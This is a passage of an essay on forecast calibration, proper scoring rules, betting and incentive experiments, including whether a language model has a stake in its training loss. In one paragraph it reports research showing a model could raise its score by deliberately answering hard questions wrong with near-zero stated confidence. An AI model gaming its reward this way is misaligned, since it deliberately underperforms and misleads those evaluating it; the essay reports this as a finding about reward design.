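If every band is off, there is always such a pair. It can't have rained too seldom in the lowest band, because a share can't be less than zero, and it can't have rained too often in the highest, because a share can't be more than one. The errors must therefore switch from "too often" to "too seldom" somewhere in between.

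The border between the 35% and 45% forecast bands is 40%. Suppose it has rained on three more of the 35% days than a 40% rate would have produced, and on one fewer of the 45% days. Under the recipe, the forecaster says 45% with probability 3/4 and 35% with probability 1/4. Rain after a 45% forecast reduces that band's error from 1 to 0.4, while rain after a 35% forecast increases that band's error from 3 to 3.6. The sum of the two squared errors starts at 10, and the table gives its value a day later.

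| | After a 45% forecast (3 times in 4) | After a 35% forecast (1 time in 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 9.16 | 13.96 | 10.36 |
| Dry | 10.96 | 7.76 | 10.16 |

The adversary can barely increase the average, whichever weather he picks. The same holds in general: the sum of squared errors over all ten bands grows by less than 1 per day on average, so after $T$ days it should be no more than $T$. The errors themselves then add up to at most about $\sqrt{10T}$ days. After 100,000 forecasts that is 1,000 days, which makes an average error of one percentage point beyond the edges of the bands. (For daily weather, 100,000 forecasts would take over 270 years, but some computer systems make that many in an afternoon.)

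Narrower bands reduce the rounding error but take longer to fill. With the best compromise, the total error over $T$ forecasts grows like $T^{2/3}$, so cutting the average error to a tenth takes a thousand times as many forecasts. Nobody could improve on that guarantee for more than two decades. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) lowered the exponent from 0.667 to 0.663, which reduces the thousand to about 930. These guarantees hold against the worst possible adversary, and ordinary weather is not adversarial.

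The program needs to be given the outcome after every forecast, so its calibration comes from feedback alone, with no gain or loss involved. But its forecasts can hardly be honest reports of its uncertainty, because when it picks 45% over 35% by tossing a coin, neither number is its credence.

### Calibration without expertise

The theorem doesn't guarantee resolution, so the program's forecasts may be no more useful than Ada's constant 30%. Foster and Hart (2022) point out in *Calibeating* that any forecaster can guarantee calibration by running one of these procedures and ignoring everything she knows about the weather. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of an expert than calibration alone.

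Stricter tests don't necessarily help. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of days and reliably pass a forecaster who knows the true chances. For every such test, an ignorant forecaster has a randomized strategy that will probably pass too. A good calibration record is therefore rather weak evidence that a judge knows anything, although the strategy may need an impractical amount of computation, and comparing the forecaster with a well-informed rival can expose the ignorance.

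A knowledgeable forecaster's predictions can also be calibrated. Foster and Hart's procedure replaces each of her forecasts with the share of earlier days with the same forecast on which it rained. Cleo, the overconfident forecaster from earlier, says "100%" when the chance of rain is 90%. Once she has said it often enough, the procedure changes her forecast to about 90%. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error, even if an adversary chooses both the weather and the original forecasts.

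Feedback corrects the calibration here, but the resolution has to come from Cleo. A defender of stakes could reply that something must have made her study the sky. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people acquire knowledge, and a defender who falls back on it has given up the claim that calibration itself requires stakes.

The person who uses a forecast may have plenty to lose. A farmer, for example, might decide each day whether to cover her hay by choosing what would be best if the forecast were the true chance of rain. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that if the forecasts are calibrated, she couldn't have done noticeably better by making a different choice on all the days with a 30% forecast. The same is true for every other user who acts on the forecasts this way, provided that the amounts they stand to gain or lose are bounded. Taleb and Sandis would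 object to that condition, since the disasters they worry about have no obvious upper limit, but giving the forecaster skin in the game wouldn't remove it.

### Accuracy instead of money

According to the Dutch book argument, inconsistent credences are flawed because they lead to a sure loss, so the argument depends on a bettor who minds losing. The philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that doesn't involve betting in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). Joyce thinks a credence should be as close as possible to the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose someone's credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain. The table gives the average squared distance from the truth for those credences and for an alternative pair.

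| Credence in rain, in no rain | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The second pair is more accurate whatever the weather, so anyone who cares about accuracy has a reason to abandon the first. Any pair that doesn't add up to 1 can be improved in the same way. On a graph with one credence on each axis, the two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both lie on the line where the credences add up to 1, and moving straight toward a line takes you closer to every point on it. Joyce's theorem extends this result to all the rules of probability and to a family of inaccuracy measures.

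Joyce's ideal reasoner is an "accuracy miser", who wants accuracy the way a miser wants money, so nobody has to pay or punish her to make her seek it. Richard Pettigrew has since developed the idea into accuracy-first epistemology. On this view, accuracy is the only thing that makes a credence good in itself, and other rules, such as how to revise a credence given new evidence, are supposed to follow from that.

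The choice of inaccuracy measure matters. If one adds up the distances without squaring them, both pairs in the table score 0.6 if it rains and 1.4 if it doesn't, so there is no longer any reason to switch. Maher argues in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of Joyce's conditions on a measure of inaccuracy are implausible, and that the proof fails without them.

The usual reply is that plain distance is a bad measure because it isn't proper. Someone who is 60% sure of rain would expect an error of 0.48 if she kept her credence at 0.6, but only 0.40 if she raised it to 1. To minimize her expected error, she would have to become certain without evidence for that certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, most such arguments now assume strictly proper measures, under which she would expect the least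 error by keeping her credence at 0.6. Pruss, developing a point by John Norton, objects that this assumption unfairly favors the probability rules. He thinks the accuracy arguments provide some evidence for those rules "but not very much".

The reply seems good enough to rule out plain distance, because a measure that favors unfounded certainty doesn't measure what people mean by accuracy. It doesn't address other reasons for rejecting the probability rules. The disagreement is about how to measure error, so giving the reasoner something to lose wouldn't resolve it.

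A bigger limitation is that the argument, like the Dutch book, establishes consistency but not calibration. Cleo's credences pass this test too, but she can only discover that her 5% should be 15% by looking at what happened.

### Kind and wicked surroundings

Most people don't keep a calibration table, so they have to learn from whatever they happen to see. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* if it provides accurate and reliable feedback, and *wicked* if the feedback is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a post on an education blog, quotes Hogarth's example of a meteorologist, who works in a kind environment. She knows a lot about how weather systems develop and has plenty of current information to base her forecasts on.

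One of Hogarth's examples of a wicked learning environment is the case of an early-twentieth-century physician with a reputation for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected many of the patients he predicted would get the disease. He received plenty of feedback, but it all seemed to confirm his skill because those patients fell ill as he had predicted.

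In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein turned the idea into a rule for deciding whose intuition to trust. They had begun as opponents, Kahneman known for documenting errors of judgment and Klein for studying fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues, and the person must have had a long time to learn them, with quick and clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Their list doesn't include having something to lose. People stake fortunes on picking individual stocks, yet Kahneman and Klein use it as an example of a field that offers almost nothing to learn from.

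However, Kahneman and Klein were asking when intuitions are *right*, which is partly a matter of resolution. Even in a field with no usable cues, somebody who gives every stock a 50% chance of beating the typical one could be well calibrated. She only has to notice that she can't tell the stocks apart, which she could learn from a tally of her past picks.

Political pundits would have benefited from such a tally. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock's findings on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. A pundit who waits ten years for each result gets few chances to improve, although the delay may not be the only reason these forecasts were so far off.

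### Weather forecasters and physicians

The US National Weather Service has included a chance of rain in its public forecasts since 1965. Its forecasters make these predictions repeatedly and see each outcome within a day or so. Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler did much of the research that made these forecasters the textbook example of good calibration. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) used routine and experimental forecasts to show that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures.

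Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, asked weather forecasters for a range of temperatures and the probability that the true value would fall inside it. People in laboratory studies usually give ranges that are far too narrow when asked to do this. The forecasters had years of practice predicting temperatures but little practice stating ranges.

Physicians make judgments with much graver consequences. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead studied doctors at an outpatient clinic treating patients with possible pneumonia. The doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, even though they responded sensibly to how informative each symptom was and seemed to make correct use of how common the disease was.

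Poor feedback is one possible explanation. Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, found that the doctors relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order them for every patient who had it. Suppose 100 patients have pneumonia, 50 of them with a fever, and the doctors X-ray 40 of the feverish patients and 10 of the others. Of the 50 cases they discover, 80% have a fever, so fever looks like a much better sign of pneumonia than it is. The doctors then have even more reason to X-ray feverish patients and send the rest home. In the real clinic, the doctors favored the signs associated with the cases they had found, although those signs predicted pneumonia less accurately than the signs associated with all the cases.

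The comparison between weather forecasters and doctors doesn't establish that feedback matters and stakes don't. Weather forecasters have computer forecasts to start from, and rain may be easier to predict. The stakes may also have caused some of the doctors' error. Overlooking pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so a worried doctor might inflate the probability to be safe.

In principle, a physician who worries about missing pneumonia can still state its probability accurately. If she thinks that missing a case is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, she should treat anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 10%. Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* reports that most physicians seemed to act on a cutoff of this kind, and that the cutoffs differed widely between physicians. Differing views about the consequences should affect the cutoff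 rather than the stated probability, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether worry about missing cases also affected these physicians' probabilities.

Defenders of stakes also reply that weather forecasters have reputations to lose. But the physicians at the clinic had reputations too, along with consciences and the risk of a lawsuit, and they still weren't well calibrated. A reputation for accuracy also depends on feedback, because forecasters can't lose it until someone checks their forecasts. And reputation can reward the wrong thing when the audience has its own preferences, as Silver thinks it did at the Weather Channel.

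The experimental temperature forecasts come closest to separating the effect of reputation from that of practice. They weren't part of the routine public forecast, so the public couldn't blame forecasters for errors, yet they were reliable. The forecasters still had a little professional pride at stake because researchers were looking at the results. A cleaner test would be to X-ray every patient who comes to the clinic with a cough, tell the physicians all the results, and change nothing else about their jobs. If the physicians' probability estimates then became accurate, they already had enough at stake and had lacked only feedback.

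## Is a scoring rule already a stake?

Someone who thinks calibration requires stakes can accept the evidence about weather forecasters and self-calibrating programs and still argue that a fair score is itself a consequence. On this view, a forecaster graded by Brier score already has something to lose, and so does a language model in training.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a judge's credence in rain is $q$, but she states the probability $p$. With probability $q$ it rains and she loses $(1-p)^2$. Otherwise she loses $p^2$. Her expected loss is

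$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on what she says, and the squared term is smallest when $p = q$, so the Brier score is proper. A dishonest report raises her expected loss by the squared term. If she believes 90%, that is 0.09 when she says 60% but only 0.01 when she says 80%.

With absolute error, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + (1-2q)p$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so the best report is always at one end of the scale. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not should say 100%, and anyone who thinks it less likely should say 0%. Ben, the calibrated forecaster who says 90% on 20 days and 15% on 80, has an average absolute error of 0.24. He could cut it to 0.14 by saying 100% and 0% instead.

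Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) gives an even odder example. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. Whichever ball comes out, a person who gives each color a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, while a person who gives each color a probability of zero has a total absolute error of 1.

So a score can have real consequences and still reward poor calibration. A large prize for low absolute error would strongly motivate forecasters to overstate their confidence.

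### A score as a crowd of decisions

Levinstein's main example is a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day costs her 2 units of annoyance, and getting wet without it costs her 3. If her credence in rain is $q$, she expects to lose $2(1-q)$ by taking it and $3q$ by leaving it, so she should take it when $q$ is above 2/5. In general, if a false alarm costs $f$ and a miss costs $m$, she should act when her credence exceeds the threshold

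$$t = \frac{f}{f+m}$$

Dividing both costs by $f+m$ turns them into $t$ for a false alarm and $1-t$ for a miss. The sum $f+m$ is the size of the stakes and does not affect the choice. She should use the same threshold if the costs are 2,000 and 3,000.

A single decision like this is a crude test of a forecast, since she would take an umbrella at either 41% or 99%. Suppose ten people with thresholds of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% all rely on Ada, who says 30% every day. The three with thresholds below 30% take umbrellas. If the day is dry, they lose 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, which averages 0.045 over all ten people. If it rains, the other seven get wet, and their losses average 0.245 over all ten. Ada's Brier scores for those two days are 0.09 and 0.49, exactly twice the average losses.

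The same thing happens with a threshold at every point between 0 and 1. On a dry day, everyone with a threshold below the stated probability $p$ has a false alarm. On a rainy day, everyone with a threshold above $p$ has a miss. The average losses are

$$\text{dry: } \int_0^p t\,dt = \frac{p^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{rain: } \int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

Each is half the Brier score. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023) double the costs in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* and get the whole Brier score. A forecaster who believes 90% but says 60% misleads only the people with thresholds between those numbers. With people at every threshold, any dishonest report misleads somebody, so only an honest report gets the best expected score.

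Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, showed that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a mixture of such decisions. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), Shuford and colleagues studied an earlier version in 1966. Scores differ only in how much weight they give to each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the log score uses the weight $1/(t(1-t))$, which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. The extra weight near the extremes suits some decisions there. Levinstein points out that a homeowner would pay far more for fire insurance if the risk were 1% than if it were 0.01%. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million would hardly matter to her, and the log score still gives it substantial weight.

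Schervish's result gives some support to the view that calibration requires stakes. Philosophers who value accuracy for its own sake struggle to explain why only proper measures should count. Levinstein's explanation is that accuracy gets its value from what is at stake in the decisions that credences guide, so someone who doesn't yet know which decisions she will face should rate her credences with a proper score.

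However, the forecaster doesn't have to be one of the people making the decisions. Ada's score gets worse on a rainy day even if nobody in town uses her forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The score summarizes what would happen to people who relied on her.

A real stake may also require less calibration than a score does. Loveday and colleagues give the example of a city that will cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. The city has a lot to lose, but for that decision it doesn't matter whether the chance is 61% or 95%, since it will cancel either way. Those two forecasts would get different Brier scores, even if no money depended on the score.

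### Penalties for wrong answers

Exams often use one threshold at a time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose exams for language models that state the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model with credence $q$ in its answer can expect

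$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from giving it. This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$, the *confidence threshold*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and it always pays to guess. A multiple-choice exam with five options that deducts a quarter of a point has a threshold of 20%, so a blind guess breaks even.

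This choice has the same structure as the umbrella decision. If the points are multiplied by $1-t$, a wrong answer loses $t$, like a false alarm, and abstaining when one would have been right forgoes $1-t$, like a miss. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) explains that, apart from scaling and a term that depends only on correctness, the exam score is one of the simple scores in Schervish's mixture. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) links the exam score to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to classify a case. If a question has only two possible answers, one of them is at least 50% likely, so abstaining can be the better choice only when the threshold is above one half.

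Kalai and colleagues show that an examiner can create the same incentive without a penalty by awarding $t$ points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the test-taker is more than 75% confident.

An exam with one threshold, like the umbrella decision, doesn't distinguish 76% confidence from 99%. To reward calibration at every level of confidence, an examiner would need many thresholds. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding up the exam score over a range of thresholds gives a proper reward for stated confidence.

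### When the log score is money

With the right kind of betting, a score and a financial stake are the same thing. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler whose private wire carries baseball results before the bookmakers hear them. The line is noisy, so the gambler has to decide how much to bet on results that may be wrong.

Suppose the chance of rain is 70% every day, and a bookmaker offers even odds, doubling any money placed on the right outcome. A bettor splits all her wealth between rain and dry in proportion to her credences. If her credence in rain is $p$, her wealth is multiplied by $2p$ when it rains and by $2(1-p)$ when it doesn't. The average growth in the logarithm of her wealth is

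$$0.7\ln(2p) + 0.3\ln(2(1-p))$$

The last column below shows what \$1 becomes after 100 days, 70 of them rainy.

| Credence in rain | Average log growth per day | \$1 after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | \$1 |
| 60% | 0.061 | \$432 |
| 70% | 0.082 | \$3,745 |
| 80% | 0.054 | \$224 |
| 90% | −0.071 | Less than a tenth of a cent |
| 100% | Minus infinity | Nothing |

The bettor does best when her credence matches the true chance. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, explains that if a gambler bets this way, the growth in the logarithm of her money is her log score minus the bookmaker's. Even odds correspond to a forecast of 50%, so the bettor gains whenever her credence is closer to the truth than 50%, as measured by the log score. A credence of 90% is on the right side of 50%, but it is so overconfident that she would have done better by copying the bookmaker.

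The result depends on reinvesting the winnings. Without reinvestment, a gambler can have money at stake every day and no pressure to be calibrated. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. He should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected payoff. At even odds, he should bet on rain whether his credence is 70% or 90%, so his overconfidence costs him nothing. For the same reason, the overconfident Cleo could win as much as Ben when they traded one ticket a day.

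Kelly also writes that the reason for maximizing log growth "has nothing to do with" the value the gambler places on money. It is just that repeated bets multiply wealth, and multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms. A program that had no use for money would get just as rich by splitting its bets the same way. (Whether real markets reward accurate traders like this is a separate question.)

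### What a bigger stake changes

If an employer multiplies the Brier score by a positive number $k$, the expected loss becomes $k(p-q)^2 + kq(1-q)$, which is still smallest at $p=q$. A forecaster who loses a cent per point and one who loses \$10,000 per point should therefore both report their honest probability, if they care only about their average payment.

The size of the stake can still affect how hard they work. Ada's average Brier score is 0.21 and Ben's is 0.12, so learning to forecast like Ben would save her $0.09k$ a day. If she would pay \$2 to avoid studying the weather maps each morning, studying them is worthwhile only when $k$ is above about \$22. But Ada is already perfectly calibrated, so studying would improve only her resolution. Cleo could fix her calibration by keeping a tally of her forecasts, but that would save her only $0.01k$ a day, or 22 cents when $k$ is \$22.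 If she would pay more than that to avoid keeping the tally, she has no financial reason to correct her overconfidence.

Raftery and a co-author write in a 2004 technical report that strictly proper scores encourage forecasters "to make careful assessments and to be honest". A tiny payment is enough to make forecasters honest if nothing else influences what they report, but getting them to take care can require a large one.

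Often something other than the score also influences the report. A television forecaster might gain a cent's worth of goodwill for every percentage point she adds to the chance of rain. If she also loses \$5 times her Brier score, she does best to overstate the chance by 10 points. If she loses \$50 times the score, she does best to overstate it by 1 point. The bigger stake makes her more honest, but only because it outweighs another stake, the goodwill she gains by overstating.

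Tan and colleagues show that when a Brier penalty is added to a reward for correct answers and is large enough relative to that reward, a model can score higher by deliberately answering a hard question wrong and stating almost no confidence.

MacKay points out that a forecaster's bonus should be proportional to her score. A fixed bonus for each day when her Brier score is below 0.05, for example, could reward her for misreporting her beliefs. If she believes rain is 70% likely and says so, she scores 0.09 or 0.49 and never gets the bonus. If she says 80%, she scores 0.04 whenever it rains, so she believes she has a 70% chance of getting it.

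A winner-takes-all prize causes similar problems. MacKay won the first football prediction tournament held by the mathematics department at the University of York. MacKay was leading with a few matches left and switched to more cautious probabilities to avoid being overtaken. The new probabilities turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers', which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along.

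### How money can distort an honest judge

Under a proper score, someone who wants the highest *average* payment does best by reporting honestly. But most people also dislike risk. Suppose Ben has no other money, and doubling what he has always adds the same amount to his satisfaction. An employer pays him \$100 times one minus his Brier score, and he is 90% sure it will rain.

| Ben's report | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Average payment, by his credence |
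|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | \$99 | \$19 | \$91.00 |
| 78% | \$95.16 | \$39.16 | \$89.56 |

Ben prefers to say 78%. He gives up about \$4 if it rains in return for about \$20 more if it doesn't. If he had \$1,000 in savings, he would say about 89%, because a \$100 payment would matter less to him. Offerman and Palley (2015) note in *Lossed in translation* that risk aversion pulls reports toward a fixed probability. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, that probability is 50%, the only report that pays the same whatever happens.

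The distortion can be much worse when the judge has a stake in the event itself. Suppose a farmer will have \$1,000 if it rains and \$100 if it doesn't, and feels the same way about money as Ben. She thinks rain is 70% likely, and the employer offers her the same payment scheme. Her best report is about 30%, because she will badly need money if the day is dry and so uses the forecast as insurance. Her credence may be perfectly calibrated, and she can still use it to run the farm, but the employer gets a forecast below 50% when she thinks rain is likely.

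Armantier and Treich (2013) studied these problems in *Eliciting beliefs*, using theory and experiments. They found complex distortions in risk-averse people's reports when the payments increased, when people had a financial stake in the event, and when they could hedge by taking another action. Ben would look underconfident in a calibration table, because it would rain on 90% of the days when he said 78%. So if paying people for accuracy changes their calibration in an experiment, the payments may have changed what they say without changing what they believe.

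### Does a model have a stake in its training loss?

Developers usually train language models to get the best average score, so the training objective doesn't include Ben's dislike of risk. A model's training score, with its sign set so that lower is better, is called its *loss*. Is this loss a stake for the model?

One reason to count a scoring rule as a stake is that training on it changes a model much as consequences change an animal. In a simple model, one adjustable number might set the probability of some event. Under the log score, the training algorithm pushes this number up when the event happens and down when it doesn't, in proportion to the gap between the probability and the outcome. If the model gives the event a 90% probability and it happens 7 times in 10, the number gets seven upward pushes of 0.1 and three downward pushes of 0.9, so the probability falls. At 70%, seven upward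 pushes of 0.3 and three downward pushes of 0.7 cancel out.

During training, errors make a model less likely to repeat the behavior that caused them, as a burn makes an animal less likely to touch a stove. Kalai and colleagues report that language models satisfy related forms of calibration after pretraining with the log score. They add that scores influence developers' choices of data, architectures and algorithms, so a poor score can affect which models exist. Taleb and Sandis count the removal of fools as a benefit of skin in the game, even though fools don't fear their losses. It would be inconsistent to accept that benefit but dismiss training because the model doesn't fear its loss.

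The argument against calling a scoring rule a stake is that changing a thing doesn't show that it needs or wants anything. A locksmith reshapes a key each time it fits poorly, but the key has no stake in opening the door. The deaths of other animals shaped an animal's reflexes in a similar way. But the animal also feels pain and needs food, and nothing in the training procedure requires a model to have similar feelings or needs.

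The arithmetic of training also fits poorly with the idea that loss hurts the model. Adding 1,000 to the loss on every example doesn't affect training, because the algorithm uses only how the loss changes as the parameters change, whereas losing 1,000 more units of food would matter to an animal. Multiplying the loss by ten can make the parameter updates larger, though some common algorithms cancel out that effect. But a bigger stake affects an honest person mainly by giving them a reason to try harder, and multiplying the loss doesn't give the model such a reason.

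Another difference is whether the test-taker is told the penalty before answering. A student who is told that wrong answers lose 3 points can leave a question blank. Kalai and colleagues note that examiners have traditionally applied such penalties when scoring a model's answers, without stating them in the prompt. The model then can't adjust its answers to avoid the penalty, though later training can change how it answers. Stating the penalty may not be enough either: when Moon raised the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90% for a set of small open models, they abstained no more often.

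A trained model might still come to represent its reward and want it. Its behavior could be evidence of this, but a loss function alone isn't enough to show it.

Both sides have a point because they mean different things by a stake. If being changed by one's errors counts as a stake, language models have stakes in training. So does Foster and Vohra's program, which uses its past errors to choose its next forecast. On that definition, the claim that calibration requires stakes means only that a judge must respond to feedback, which the feedback side already believes. If a stake requires wanting or needing something, the calibration of pretrained models is evidence against the claim, unless it comes from the stakes of the people who wrote the training text.

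## Does paying people make them better calibrated?

In theory, a payment based on a proper score gives people a reason to report honestly, and a bigger payment gives them a reason to work harder. Neither would help someone who is already honest and trying hard but doesn't realize she is wrong.

Some experiments pay people for correct answers, which rewards careful thinking but not honesty about how sure they are. Others pay people for stating their confidence accurately, which should reward both.

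### A month's income for the right answer

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with some of the largest payments. In it, 1,236 university students in Nairobi first answered two questions with no bonus. They then answered two questions of another kind, one of which was picked at random and paid a bonus if they got it right. Each session was randomly assigned a bonus of about \$1.30 or \$130. The larger sum was more than the median student's monthly income.

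All the questions were of kinds people commonly get wrong. In one, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. What is the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer? Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. The answer is therefore 8 out of about 103, or just under 8%. Most people give a much higher figure.

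| Type of question | Correct with \$1.30 bonus | Correct with \$130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Trick arithmetic | 38% | 48% |
| Cancer test or similar, in percentages | 11% | 8% |
| The same, in numbers of people | 25% | 33% |
| Which cards to turn over to check a rule about numbers and colors | 19% | 14% |
| The same, with a rule about the drinking age | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement in trick arithmetic is statistically significant. In a sixth task, the students' estimates of unfamiliar quantities shifted toward an irrelevant number they had just seen, about as much with the large bonus as with the small one.

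The students tried harder for \$130, spending 39% longer on each question. But across the tasks, each extra minute was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of being right. One arithmetic question says that a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and that the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings. The tempting answer is 10, but anyone who checks it can find the right one. Checking doesn't help a student who doesn't know how to combine the figures in the cancer question. Enke and colleagues conclude that such a student lacks the right way of looking at the problem.

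Afterward, the students rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 7. Their ratings for the trick arithmetic averaged 6.2, although only 39% of all their answers to it were right. Their confidence barely changed with the size of the bonus, even when it was worth a month's income. The ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't go in a calibration table, and nobody paid the students to rate themselves accurately.

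The result differed from what economists and students had predicted. Enke and colleagues asked 68 of them to forecast it, with a \$100 prize for the best set of predictions. On average, the respondents expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the large one to improve it by another 25%.

Other studies of payment for correct answers have found small benefits. In an experiment on six classic biases described in *Reducing cheap talk?* (Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf, 2025), payment raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023) combined studies of the error of rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone, such as "rain and wind tomorrow" as more likely than "rain tomorrow". Across 3,276 participants, payment raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.4. If 30% of unpaid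 people avoided the error, about 38% of paid people would. Larger payments worked no better than smaller ones.

### People will bet on their overconfidence

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people state high confidence casually and would back down if they had to bet on it. They asked people general-knowledge questions and had them state the odds that each answer was right. The participants were consistently overconfident, but they believed their odds enough to stake money on them.

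Such bets can be very bad. Suppose someone gives odds of 50 to 1 that she is right, but is right only 80% of the time. At those odds she should be willing to risk \$50 to win \$1, and she would lose an average of \$9.20 per bet. Tabarrok's "tax on bullshit" wouldn't change what she says, because she believes the odds she gives.

People don't always choose to bet on themselves, though. *Overconfident* (Hoelzl and Rustichini, 2005) studied whether people would rather have a prize depend on their placing in the top half of a group or on a random draw. Their choices suggested overconfidence on an easy, familiar task and underconfidence on an unfamiliar one. This shift was significant when money was at stake, so money evidently didn't make everyone more accurate.

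This kind of choice is also a poor measure of calibration. Suppose 20 people out of 100 know that they did terribly on a test, and the other 80 can't tell how they compare with one another. Fifty of those 80 must be in the top half, so each has a 62.5% chance of being there. All 80 should bet on themselves, and nobody is overconfident.

### Gains raise confidence and losses lower it

Lebreton, Langdon and colleagues (2018), in *Two sides of the same coin*, paid people for the accuracy of their confidence ratings. In the first experiment, 24 people briefly saw two striped patches, chose the one with the higher contrast and said how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. After each choice but before the confidence rating, the screen showed whether they could gain €1, lose €1 or neither, so the amount could affect their confidence but not their choice.

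Under this payment method, someone says she is 75% sure of her choice, and a computer draws a random number between 50 and 100. If the number is higher than hers, say 86, she plays a lottery with an 86% chance of winning. If it is lower, she wins if her choice was correct. If she is 75% sure but says 90%, a draw of 86 leaves her with a 75% chance of winning instead of the 86% chance the lottery would have given her. Averaged over all possible draws, this exaggeration lowers her chance of winning by $(0.90-0.75)^2$, or 2.25 percentage points, which is the same squared penalty as in the Brier score.

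When people could gain or lose money, their confidence better distinguished their right choices from their wrong ones, which is an improvement in resolution. But their confidence also rose when they could gain and fell when they could lose. With no money at stake, they were overconfident by about 11 points. Each euro shifted that by a little under 3 points, so they were overconfident by roughly 14 points when they could gain €1 and 8 points when they could lose €1.

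People may have failed to correct this partly because it cost them so little. By the squared formula, being 14 points overconfident lowers the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points, which is worth 2 cents when the prize is €1. People also had no obvious way to notice the shift, and it doesn't seem to have been a strategy. In one version of a second experiment, Lebreton and colleagues paid only for correct choices, so nobody could earn anything by adjusting a confidence rating. Gains still raised confidence and losses still lowered it, but the improvement in resolution disappeared. Apparently, people judged how sure they were more carefully only when they were paid for it.

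Two more experiments varied the amount from 10 cents to €2. Larger amounts shifted confidence more, and losses shifted it about 50% more than gains of the same size. Larger amounts didn't improve resolution any further.

Of the results in these experiments, the effect of losses comes closest to supporting the view that a judge needs something to lose. Lebreton and colleagues suggest that the prospect of a loss may really improve calibration, or may just lower everyone's confidence, which helps people who are overconfident. They propose repeating the experiment with a task on which people are underconfident. If a loss made those people even less confident, it would be affecting their mood rather than their judgment. The second explanation seems more likely to me, because gains had the opposite effect even though both kinds of payment reward the same report.

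Paying people this way can also appeal to their desire for control. Stating a higher number makes it more likely that the prize will depend on their own performance instead of a lottery, which many people prefer. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* estimates that, under this payment method, this preference makes people's reports about themselves 18% higher than their true beliefs. It attributes at least 68% of what would usually be counted as overconfidence to deliberate overreporting. The desire for control doesn't explain why the prospect of a loss lowered confidence in the striped-patch experiments, but it may make overconfidence look worse than it is in other studies that pay this way.

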